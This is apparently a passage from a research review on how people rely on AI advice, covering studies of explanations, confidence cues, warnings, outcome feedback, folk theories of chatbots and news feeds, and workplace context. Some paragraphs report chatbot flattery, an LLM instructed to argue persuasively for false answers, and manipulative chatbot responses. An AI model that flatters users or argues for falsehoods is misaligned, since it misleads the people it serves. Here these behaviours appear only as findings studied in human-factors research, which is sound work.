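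The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim, and a user who never clicks can't tell. Even in this experiment, the presence of links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when Theta was wrong.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil and then put the country's population at 213 million out of about 430 million. Participants still agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. This evidence comes from only three questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

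Explanations can improve average results while making the remaining errors harder to catch, so designers shouldn't necessarily remove them. With sources and an explanation, participants were right 79.9 per cent of the time when Theta was right and 23.1 per cent when it was wrong. With sources alone, the figures were 73.4 and 31.8 per cent. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, adding the explanation would produce more right answers overall once the model was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, as many products will be.

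Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object more strongly to explanations, specifically to the common technique of using a second, simpler model to explain a complex one. They argue that if the simpler model matched everything the complex one computes, people could already understand the complex one and wouldn't need an explanation. The explanation must therefore leave something out or get something wrong, and users can't tell where. They would rather have experts check the system's outputs.

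This objection is weaker against an explanation about the world, because anyone can check a population figure without knowing how the model produced it. But users mix up the two kinds. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

### Stated confidence

Another approach is to tell users how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information currently reaches users. For multiple-choice questions, they defined the LLM's confidence as the probability it assigned internally to its chosen answer. Participants saw only the answer and the explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across the main experiments,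 301 people judged 40 questions each.

The researchers scored both sets of estimates by AUC, which here measures how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

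Longer explanations also made participants more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training LLMs on people's preferences is partly to blame, because people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. OpenAI suggested a similar cause for ChatGPT's flattery.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the LLMs open with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People understood these phrases and adjusted their estimates of the model's accuracy. The researchers had varied the phrases independently of the model's confidence, so they simulated a better system by keeping only the cases where the two matched. People's estimates in those cases were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

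Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the LLM's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the LLM was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Few participants knew enough about the subjects to find a better answer. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to someone who can ask a colleague, look up the answer or postpone the decision.

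The model's own confidence is also a limited guide, because it can match the model's average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and reports that models' confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model must discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 questions, it would leave more than 600 unanswered. A hospital pharmacy might accept that, but few people would use such a chatbot for everyday questions.

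### Warnings and forced reflection

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in one experiment. They recruited 400 American crowdworkers to answer two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars from photographs. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time.

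One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information, and a third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument or calculation without its final answer and had to work out what it implied. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

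| Design | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice as it was | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Final answer hidden | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and hiding the answer each clearly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Both also seemed to reduce how often people followed right advice, though those drops weren't significant. The disclaimer looks best because it led people to follow wrong advice less often and right advice more often.

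There are good reasons to doubt that result. Bo and colleagues tested the same ratio of good to bad reliance 12 times, once on the logic questions and at three thresholds on the jars for each of three designs. Only the disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04), and one significant result in 12 tests could easily be luck. The groups' final accuracy didn't differ significantly either. Participants had been asked not to consult outside sources, so they had no way to verify the answers as the disclaimer told them to. If it worked, it must have been by making them pause. Each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer.

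Everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which already forces some reflection. Even so, the group with unmodified advice followed it in more than half the cases where it was wrong. Someone who pastes a question straight into a chatbot skips answering first and may well rely on the chatbot's answer more.

More demanding designs also use up people's time and goodwill. In the jar task, people spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, when they had to finish the calculation themselves, and many didn't bother to finish it. By the loosest measure, the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent. All three designs lowered people's ratings of how helpful the advice was, much as earlier work on cognitive forcing would predict.

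Warnings can also come before people start using a system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave each of 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI system that assesses photographs of skin for melanoma. The plainest introduction had no examples, while the most candid showed that rotating, blurring or brightening the same photograph could greatly change the prediction. Participants then rated 15 predictions for trust and likely accuracy, and those with the best estimates earned a bonus.

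Compared with the plainest introduction, the candid one changed people's ratings of individual predictions, but the effect was small and didn't appear on every measure. Whether the examples showed the system at its best or its worst made no difference. Participants' ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. The experiment measured trust ratings, which are a poor guide to what people would do with a real result.

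Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction for how well their trust in the predictions was calibrated. The five sets of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration, and the introductions about 3 per cent. But they mostly measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the model's performance on that person's set, so if the model did better on some sets than others, calibration would differ between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The sets explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves and the introductions about 5 per cent, so the two may have mattered about equally.

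### Feedback on outcomes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do find out who was right. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

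The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser was right every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in. Participants who received feedback learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Gave in to helpful adviser | To mixed adviser | To unhelpful adviser |
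|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students | One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 97 students | One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: LLM adviser, 140 adults | One they were sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
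| 4: human adviser, 123 adults | One they were sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The first two experiments took place at different times, so in the third the researchers assigned feedback at random, and the pattern held. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent was not significant. The other 217 students in the third experiment got a one-line hint from an "LLM assistant" instead of a conversation. They gave in less often, but they too distinguished a good record from a bad one only with feedback. The rates were 25 per cent for a good record and 6 per cent for a bad one with feedback, and 19 and 16 per cent without it.

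On the last question of the third experiment, participants had chosen the right answer with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the LLM always argued for the wrong one. Of those with a helpful adviser, 67 per cent gave up their right answer. Feedback had taught them how good the adviser had been so far, but not how to spot a mistake. Averaged over the helpful and unhelpful advisers, people gave in to the wrong answer 44 per cent of the time with feedback and 43 per cent without it. In ordinary use a reliable adviser is seldom wrong, so learning to trust it would usually help. But in the terms that Guo and colleagues use, feedback corrected how much people relied on each adviser and did little to improve their discrimination between good and bad advice.

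Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and then falls if people see mistakes. In the fourth experiment, people gave in to the LLM in 83 per cent of disagreements in their first conversation, before it had any track record, and a perfect record raised this only to 90 per cent. But in the third experiment, people gave in to the helpful LLM much more often with feedback than without it, which complicates the conclusion. Seeing an adviser proved right may build trust when people are sure of their own answer.

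People's opinions of the adviser were often more accurate than their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants with the unhelpful LLM rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still gave in to it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of people would have changed their answer by chance on questions they felt so unsure about. People who enjoy hard thinking resisted somewhat better, which fits the earlier result on cognitive forcing. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no difference.

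The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the LLM's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. This doesn't show that people trust a machine more because it is a machine, since nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, although 94 per cent of those with the LLM guessed correctly. The LLM's messages were also about four times as long, and the human advisers were other participants who had to argue for an assigned answer, often on a subject they knew little about. A doctor or a teacher might have done much better. A perfect record helped the LLM far more than the humans, perhaps because the humans' weak explanations cancelled out the trust they gained by being right.

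These experiments give good evidence that people can learn from quick, certain verdicts, but they are a poor guide to how fast people would learn in daily life. Participants earned nothing for right answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. In three of the experiments, they were all students at one American university. The researchers also told the LLM to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could, whereas a chatbot that is simply mistaken may show more signs of doubt. An adviser that is always wrong is also easy to catch. With feedback in the first experiment, even the difference between the helpful and mixed advisers (95 against 80 per cent) was not statistically significant.

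### Which tasks supply feedback

In the experiments, feedback was immediate and certain, and it applied to a single piece of advice. Few of the tasks people use machine learning for provide feedback like this.

| Task | When the outcome becomes known | What makes it hard to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has automatic tests | Seconds or minutes | The tests may miss a fault |
| Responding to a sepsis alert | Hours or days | Treatment may prevent the sepsis that the alert predicted |
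| Approving a loan | Up to two years | The lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid |
| Advising a student at risk of dropping out | Years | The advice, money and family events all affect the result |
| Deciding whether to leave a job | Years, or never | Nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out |

Programmers are fairly well placed to notice errors, as is anyone who can check an answer more easily than produce it. Many people who consult chatbots are badly placed to do so because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people tend to ask about things they don't already know.

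Feedback also becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and a user checks 20 answers from one of them without knowing which it is. On average, the better model will make two mistakes and the worse one four. A user who takes three or more mistakes as a sign of the worse model will misjudge the better one about 32 per cent of the time and the worse one about 21 per cent. Most people will never check 20 answers of the same kind, and developers may change the model before a user has checked that many.

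An organisation can learn how reliable a model is faster than any of its staff can. A nurse may see a handful of sepsis alerts a week and not hear what became of the patients, while the hospital has every patient's records. It could tell nurses how often recent alerts were right, and for which patients they tended to be wrong. The second is more useful because it helps nurses judge which alerts to rely on, as well as how much to rely on alerts overall.

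### Designing without feedback

When outcomes come late or never, a designer can provide feedback through practice cases with known answers. The melanoma experiment could easily have done this by revealing the diagnosis after each photograph, and that version would be worth running. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that if the model gets every practice case right, people may learn to accept whatever it outputs next. The cases should therefore include typical failures and show what they look like. For the skin system, that might mean showing the same mole in a sharp and a blurred photograph.

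Designers can also make checking easier. Links helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but most participants didn't use them, and the researchers suggest placing them above the explanation so people see them first. When a user lacks the time or knowledge to check, someone else has to do it. This need is the strongest part of Afroogh and colleagues' case for expert verification, and outside evaluators discovered the Epic Sepsis Model's faults through such checks. Even a well-tested system can be wrong in an individual case, so the user still has to judge each one.

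If none of this is possible, a designer may have to decide which mistake is worse. On the logic questions, hiding the final answer reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed by 19 percentage points and the share of right advice they followed by 8. Suppose a model is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements with its users. Over those 100 disagreements, hiding its answers would prevent about two harmful changes of mind and lose about seven useful ones. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful change did nearly four times as much harm as a useful one did good, which is plausible when choosing a drug dose but not when choosing a film.

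## What people believe an AI system is and how it works

Ordinary users start out with *folk theories* of a system, informal explanations of how it works and what it is trying to do. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up facts in a database will expect different mistakes from someone who thinks it guesses one word at a time, and may check different answers. Designers and teachers often hope that better folk theories will lead people to rely on systems more sensibly. Researchers have shown that a five-minute video can change some of these beliefs, but they have found much less effect on what people do.

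### Folk theories, mental models and metaphors

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the term "folk theory" for what people in Michigan believed about their thermostats. Kempton called these beliefs "folk" because a social group shares them and picks them up from everyday experience and conversation, whereas specialists learn their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. The beliefs count as theories because they apply to many similar situations, let people make predictions and guide what they do.

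A *mental model* is narrower than a folk theory. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a mental model as a functional blueprint of how someone thinks a system works. A folk theory is less formal and less mechanical, and covers people's guiding beliefs about the whole system.

A *metaphor* likens the system to something familiar and may reveal a folk theory. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Twitter and Facebook's News Feed from 3,375 people. In a second study of 1,547 people, they used statistics to group the metaphors into underlying folk theories.

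*AI literacy* differs from all of these because it implies a standard of correctness, whereas a folk theory may be right or wrong. *Generative AI Literacy* (2025), for instance, offers guidelines meant to help people use generative AI "in an efficient, ethical, and informed way".

| Term | What it might look like for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Folk theory | "It agrees with me because the company wants me to come back" |
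| Mental model | "My question goes to a database, and the program summarises what it finds" |
| Metaphor | "It's a parrot" |
| AI literacy | Knowing that a chatbot can invent a source, and how to check one |

### What users believed about the news feed

Much of the research on folk theories of algorithms began with Facebook's News Feed, which shows each user only some of their friends' posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users for *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* and found that 25 didn't know about the filtering. When these users missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

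The researchers then showed each person their own feed next to everything their friends had posted. People who hadn't known that an algorithm selected the posts had found other explanations for the missing ones. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. Others had drawn conclusions about the friendship, and one said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

Some people saw the feed every day without knowing it was filtered. All 15 people who knew about the filter posted at least occasionally and had changed their feed settings. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Active use may have taught them about the filter, but people who know about a filter also have more reason to look for its settings.

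In a second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories from interviews with 40 users. The news site Quartz listed them in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. Some people thought they saw more from friends they interacted with, or that posts with more likes reached more people. Others thought Facebook favoured new friends, or picked posts at random. Some saw Facebook as all-seeing and ultimately unknowable, a theory the researchers called the Eye of Providence.

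A theory of how a feed works may not give people a way to change it. When asked how they would gain control of their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories, saying they would interact more or less with particular friends or change the settings. Eight of the 40 participants couldn't think of anything to try.

Still, many people act on what they believe. Of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up email two to six months after the 2015 interviews, 83 per cent said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some visited friends' pages to make those friends reappear in their feed, and others became choosier about what they "liked". One left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. These changes are self-reported, and nobody checked whether the new tactics worked. A wrong theory can also lead people to treat others unfairly. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research in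 which users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when in fact the feed showed so many because they were popular.

DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 to find out where such theories come from, and asked them to arrange cards showing what might affect who saw their posts. About 89 per cent drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with outside sources such as friends or magazine articles. For example, an exchange student living in the United States rejected the idea that Instagram used location, because posts from friends there didn't appear ahead of posts from Singapore.

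The researchers then handed out more cards with other possible factors. They judged that 17 of the 28 people had flexible theories that they readily revised, and that eight had rigid ones. People with rigid theories tended to draw elaborate inferences from their own observations of the platform. The sample was small and young, but the result suggests that people whose theories most need correcting may be the least willing to revise them.

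### What people believe about chatbots

Users can ask a chatbot how it works, which they can't do with a news feed. The chatbot's answers aren't necessarily accurate, but users may believe them, as some did in Kim and colleagues' study.

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople about chatbots. The participants' folk theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, its characteristics, and what users can expect from it. People formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them with familiar objects. Li and colleagues conclude that the theories shaped how people used chatbots. Focus groups are good for finding out what people think, but they can't easily show whether a theory led to a habit or the person came up with the theory afterwards to explain the habit.

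Each way of forming a theory can mislead. The term "machine learning" could easily suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. But the product can feed earlier messages back into the model, or store notes about the user separately and add them to later prompts. A chatbot may therefore avoid a corrected mistake for the rest of the conversation and then repeat it the next day, so trying it for an afternoon would support the mistaken theory that it learns from every conversation.

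The words people use to describe a system don't reliably show what they believe about it. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees in the United States and India lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used human terms such as "thinking". They may have meant this literally or had no better word. A Michigan farmer interviewed by Kempton had an essentially correct theory of the heating system, but called it "she" and said that once the house was warm enough, "she'll kick off automatically".

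People sometimes trust a system because it seems simple. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through a hotel booking with two chatbots and draw where their data went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel search, while ChatGPT used a plug-in from Expedia, a separate company. The researchers identified four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot simply represented its parent company.

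Participants had simpler and more consistent mental models of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, which the researchers attributed to its simplicity. However, the study compared only two products, so participants' opinions of Google and OpenAI could also explain the difference. Participants also used invented personal details and had little to lose. Their greater trust in the ChatGPT arrangement is hard to justify on privacy grounds, because booking through ChatGPT and Expedia gives a second company access to the customer's data.

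Beliefs about how chatbots normally behave can also make manipulation harder to notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative response and a neutral one. People readily objected to false authority, sexualised role-play, intrusive questions and signs of a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness or accepted them as ordinary chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. This may help explain why trial users liked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. The manipulative responses were probably easier to spot in the study than they would be in daily use, because each appeared next to a neutral one.

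Most participants who recognised manipulation resisted it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was responsible. People who blame their own wording will probably rewrite the question, while those who blame the company may complain or switch products.

### From message to belief

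Folk theories are useful for improving reliance on AI only if a message can change what people believe and the new belief changes what they do. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*.

The first study, run in November 2024, used responses from 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes, and a fourth watched nothing. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and gave the same account of how LLMs learn from data. The rest of each video differed. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All four groups then rated, from 1 to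 7, how far LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like LLMs are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

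The companion video raised people's ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The increase remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so people seem to have drawn conclusions beyond what the video said. Even after the video, the average emotional rating was close to the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos didn't noticeably change people's beliefs about mental capacities.

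People who thought LLMs had more of a mind didn't necessarily trust them more. Trust in LLMs' output averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. The other two groups fell in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video). A company that wants customers to trust its chatbot's answers might therefore do better to present it as a tool.

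Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings of LLMs' mental capacities. Their confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 among those who watched no video. The videos gave very different impressions of LLMs, so this extra confidence can't all have been justified.

Participants answered the questions right after watching the video, and some may have repeated what they thought it had taught them. Still, the companion video had a similar effect on a new sample of 604 people in August 2025. By then, people rated LLMs' cognitive capacities somewhat lower overall (5.22, down from 5.58 for the same capacities nine months earlier), perhaps because they had become more familiar with the technology.

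Using an LLM may also weaken the message. In the second study, some people rated LLMs after answering questions with help from one that was often wrong, while others did the rating first. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who used the LLM first rated its cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who did the rating first. The tool group showed a similar drop, although there was no significant difference across all four groups combined.

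A short introduction can also affect how people see a chatbot. In 2023 Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk to the same chatbot after telling them it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People who saw it as caring also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. But not everyone believed the introduction, and this result compares people by what they believed rather than by what they were told. Someone inclined to like chatbots might both see the chatbot as caring and rate it highly.

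### From belief to behaviour

Chen and colleagues' second study also measured reliance. The 604 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional LLM from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with an explanation that contradicted itself. In one case, Theta's answer was that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but according to the explanation, Jamaica's government had completely banned diving there.

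Overall, the videos had almost no effect on how often people agreed with Theta. Agreement ranged from 74.4 per cent after the tool video to 76.6 per cent after the companion video, and the differences weren't significant. People in all groups agreed less often when the explanation contradicted itself (62 per cent) than when it was consistent (85 per cent). The drop was significantly larger after the machine video, from 87 to 57 per cent.

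Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant. That may be true, but in this experiment distrusting contradictory explanations couldn't improve anyone's results on average, because those explanations came with right answers as often as with wrong ones. Participants answered correctly about 45 per cent of the time whether or not the explanation was contradictory. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a sign that something is wrong, so people who notice one could benefit from being suspicious.

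In an exploratory analysis, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs agreed with Theta more often. Their ratings of emotional capacities were not significantly related to agreement. The relationship with cognitive capacities was weak. By the paper's estimate, agreement rises from about 75 to 78 per cent with an extra point on the seven-point scale. The relationship may not be causal, since general enthusiasm for AI could raise both.

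The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. Even if higher ratings cause more agreement, that should increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, which an experiment with 150 people in each group couldn't reliably detect. A message can therefore change beliefs that affect reliance without having much practical effect on reliance itself.

In a 2024 experiment, Kloft and colleagues told people that an AI would adapt a letter-recognition task to them, and that this would make their performance either better or worse. There was no AI. Participants expected to do better whichever description they heard, and they did somewhat better when they thought the AI was present. Their existing belief that AI helps evidently outweighed the researchers' warning, and it seems to have affected their behaviour. However, the result concerns effort and attention, and the participants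 had no advice to accept or reject.

Tully and colleagues reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI. They think this is because people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical. This doesn't show that education protects people from overreliance, because being willing to use a system is different from accepting its mistakes. A novice who uses a chatbot every day to tidy up emails may be relying on it sensibly. The finding is also a correlation, so it doesn't show what would happen if the novice took a course. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people who watched a five-minute video about how LLMs generate text felt more positive about LLMs than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48). Years of experience might have a different effect.

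### When a false theory works

Kempton's study of how people understand thermostats shows how a false theory can be useful. In the *feedback theory*, a thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially correct. In the *valve theory*, the dial works like a tap or a car's accelerator, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory, and argued that it might work very well in daily life.

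People who hold the valve theory expect a lower setting to use less fuel, and over a whole night they are right, because a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 0°C outside, keeping the house at 16°C instead of 20°C reduces the loss by about a fifth. But they go wrong when they turn the dial to 30°C to warm a cold house faster. An ordinary furnace runs at the same rate whatever the setting, so the house warms no faster and may end up too hot.

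The theory didn't fully determine what people did, either. One of Kempton's interviewees, Bill, believed that a higher setting would heat the house faster, but he thought it was sinful to use the thermostat that way. He sometimes chose the temperature he wanted and waited, as someone with the correct theory would. Kempton also had recordings of thermostat settings from houses in New Jersey, and the patterns in two of them fitted the two theories. But he hadn't interviewed the people who lived there, and he acknowledged that frequent changes could also come from family arguments about the temperature.

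DeVito and colleagues found a similar case on Instagram. A student who had moved from India wanted friends back home to see photographs of life in America, but the posts got little attention. The student noticed that search results seemed to depend on hashtags and concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. After the student started using them, more of the intended audience responded. The researchers call such a theory "good enough" because it helps someone achieve a goal, whether or not it is technically correct. The posts might have become more popular for other reasons, but the student had little to lose by adding hashtags.

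A false theory is most useful when its predictions are right in the situations a person usually meets and its mistakes do little harm. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read but careless friend will check anything important, which is sensible even if the comparison is poor. If they think of it as a search engine instead, they may assume that every source it cites exists.

Chatbots also change much faster than thermostats. Some academic publishers warn authors that LLMs may have incomplete knowledge because their training data end at a certain date. Lin points out that a product that can search for current information isn't limited to its training data. A user who learned never to ask a chatbot about recent events might avoid a feature that now works, without noticing that their idea of how the chatbot works is out of date.

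### Teaching people how a system works

Experts disagree about what LLMs are, which makes it hard to correct a false theory by teaching the true one. Some call them "stochastic parrots" or "just autocomplete", while others describe them as emerging agents or minds. Lin argues that these descriptions can be folk theories too, because the term refers to the kind of explanation, not the speaker's education. Several began as careful arguments or analogies about one feature of LLMs, and people later used them to describe the whole system.

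Some people wrongly infer that LLMs can only repeat what others have written, because they learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Lin's counterexample is AlphaEvolve, which combines an LLM with a program that tests its suggestions and keeps the best ones. When researchers applied it to 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best-known solutions to most of them and improved on several. Knowing only that the LLM predicts tokens would have been a poor guide to what the system could do.

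Lin thinks LLMs have considerable functional understanding, meaning they can use information appropriately across many tasks, but lack human-like understanding and consciousness. Researchers can test the first claim by setting LLMs tasks. The second is harder to settle because philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires a body, continued learning during use or a stable internal state, all of which Lin points out LLMs lack. So there is no agreed answer to how highly a student should rate an LLM on "having thoughts", whereas a teacher can mark a student wrong for holding the valve theory.

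People may keep their old theory even when experts agree on a different one. Kempton cites research by McCloskey on students whose everyday theory of motion contradicted classical physics. The students kept their theory after formal training and reinterpreted what they learned in class to fit it. Students who already believe that a chatbot learns from each conversation could likewise reinterpret a lesson on "machine learning" to fit that belief.

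The evidence that such teaching improves reliance is weak. Chen and colleagues' machine video made people more suspicious of contradictory explanations but didn't reduce their agreement with Theta overall. Eslami and colleagues showed people what Facebook's algorithm had hidden, without explaining how it worked, and most of those who later replied said they had changed their behaviour. Neither result shows that people became better at telling good output from bad.

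Another reason to expect little from a general lesson is that an LLM produces right and wrong answers in the same way, so knowing how it generates text doesn't show which ones to reject. In Guo and colleagues' terms, such a lesson might correct how often people follow a model, but it gives them little help with discrimination. For that, people need information that differs from one answer to the next.

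Some facts about a system help users judge which answers to rely on. Lin cites a test of current knowledge on which GPT-4's accuracy improved by 33 to 49 per cent when it received search results. A user who knows this has a reason to rely more on a chatbot's answers when they can see that it has searched. Jones and colleagues found that learning which answers turned out to be right can also change reliance. A useful experiment would teach one group how LLMs generate text and another when a particular product tends to fail, then compare their switch and hold scores with those of people who had no lesson.

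## How workplaces and institutions change what a model does

Many people encounter machine learning at work, where someone else decides when an alert appears, how long they have to read it and what happens if they ignore it. Teaching a nurse how the model works won't help if she sees the alert an hour too late.

The *social context* of a system has at least five parts, and a sepsis alert involves all of them. *Workflow* is the order in which people do things, so it determines whether the alert reaches the nurse before or after the doctor has chosen a treatment. *Staffing* is how many people are on duty and what skills they have. *Incentives* are what staff gain or lose by responding, such as a manager's praise or a longer queue. *Professional discretion* is their freedom to disagree with the model. The fifth part is the people who are affected by the system but never use it, in this case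 the patients. Liu and colleagues note that these people can only respond to a decision, appeal it or contest it, whereas the staff who use the system can choose how to act.

### Five abstraction errors

Computer scientists often describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore whatever surrounds it. This is called *abstraction*, and they could hardly build large programs without it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction misleads people who try to make machine learning fair, because fairness is a property of a whole court or employer and not of the software inside it. They describe five "traps" that this work can fall into.

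| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the result | A developer guarantees that a bail score treats racial groups alike at certain thresholds, but judges follow the score only some of the time, so the guarantee doesn't cover who goes to jail |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit | Generators and light bulbs designed in France failed in West Africa, because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity |
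| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of an idea such as fairness | Firing someone because of their race is illegal, and firing the same person for another reason may be legal, but a formula that looks only at outcomes can't tell the two apart |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it | When two similar hospitals got CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the machine and interpret its results |
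| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must involve technology | A team keeps refining a bail score without asking whether people miss court mainly because they are poor |

Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness, but the same mistakes can spoil a system that is only meant to be useful. Their argument rests on theory and historical examples, and they don't estimate how often developers make each mistake. They accept that nobody can plan for everything, and advise developers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's likely response, in whatever they design and test.

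A developer who models one county's judges closely may end up with a tool that doesn't work in the next county. But many agencies can't build their own tool. Liu and colleagues point out that agencies without the data or staff to train a model have to use a public one or buy one from a vendor, whose performance figures may come from a quite different population.

### Caseworkers who ignored the recommendations

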